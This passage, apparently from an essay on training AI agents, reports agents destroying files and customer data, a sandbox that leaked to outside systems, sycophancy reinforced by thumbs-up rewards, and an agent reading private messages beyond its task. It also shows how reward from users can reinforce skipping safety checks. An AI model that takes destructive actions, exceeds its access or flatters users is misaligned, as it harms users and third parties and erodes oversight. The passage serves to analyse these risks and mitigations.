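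It deleted about 55,550 files in less than two minutes, when only about 7,300 should have been deleted. It also damaged the project's history in Git, a program that stores earlier versions of files. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the contents needed to restore them. The agent then told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something.

The mirror was a kind of sandbox, and it failed because parts of it connected to the outside. The developer had also given the right instruction, and nothing in the agent's first ten tasks indicated what would happen on the eleventh. An agent with a one-in-eleven chance of a serious mistake on each task still has a 39% chance of completing ten tasks without one.

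Commenters on Reddit blamed the developer for neglecting basic precautions and advised saving work regularly through Git. A copy on another machine would have turned a permanent loss into a short delay. The advice is fair, but the criticism holds users responsible for an agent's errors. Those errors can also harm people who had no say in the precautions. In April 2026, Jer Crane, founder of the software company PocketOS, said that an agent had deleted three months of customer data in nine seconds. Baba Aissa (2026), in *C'est entièrement la faute de ce type*, reports that many people online blamed Crane, but the data concerned customers who had not chosen to use the agent.

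In both cases, the agents were finished products whose policies did not change as they worked, so strictly speaking, the mistakes did not happen during learning. But the cases show the damage each trial could do if a developer let agents learn on real computers.

### Learning from live users

Developers have good reason to want agents to learn from users. A sandbox can check whether a program passes its tests, but only users know whether the agent did what they needed. Their reactions, such as keeping or undoing the agent's changes, thanking it or complaining, provide a reward at almost no cost. The thumbs-up signal in OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update was a simple form of this. When an agent's trial goes badly, the user has to deal with the consequences as well as judge the result.

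Users' reactions are also a poor guide to rare, serious harm. Suppose an agent can save time by skipping a check before it deletes files. Users like the faster service, which adds 0.05 to the average reward, but once in 10,000 tasks the agent destroys something valuable. Even if that user's reaction counts as −100, the average loss is only 0.01 per task, so training still reinforces skipping the check. The penalty would have to exceed 500 to outweigh the gain. It may also come too late, because a user who approves the work today may not discover the missing files for a month.

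Having many users helps a company measure the danger but does not reduce it. To be 95% confident that an agent destroys data less than once in 100,000 tasks, a company needs about 300,000 tasks in a row without a loss. A company whose agent does a million tasks a day could run that many in about seven hours. But if the true rate is one in 100,000, about three users will lose data in those seven hours, and about ten will lose data every day after that.

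Some methods used for other risky tasks also apply here. The company can record what happens and train on the records later, after testing each new version in sandboxes. It can require a person's approval before an agent deletes files or sends money, and keep backups that the agent cannot reach. Approval works only if people read what they approve, and people who are asked fifty times a day learn to click without reading. Backups do not depend on anyone's attention, but they restore only data, so they cannot recall an email or undo a break-in on someone else's website.

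### What people still have to judge

For many requests, no program can check whether the answer is good. A program can count the words in a letter of condolence and correct its spelling, but it can't test whether the letter is kind. Developers still need comparisons and reward models for such requests. According to Lambert's introduction, RLHF is typically used for the style of a chatbot's answers, and verifiable rewards are typically used for mathematical reasoning. Lambert adds that human preferences "haven't gone away", although work on them now moves more slowly and gets less attention from the industry. Language models now supply much of the feedback that once came from people.

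A model trained mostly on problems with checkable answers still needs RLHF. Lambert names generalisation to other tasks as the main difficulty of training with verifiable rewards, and a model that learns to solve equations does not necessarily learn to explain them clearly to a twelve-year-old.

People are also needed where a check covers only part of a task. Two programs may pass the same tests even though one is readable and the other is too tangled to repair. Two agents may both book the right flight, but one may have read through the user's private messages to find the dates. A person comparing the two sessions can object to that intrusion if the record shows it and is short enough to read.
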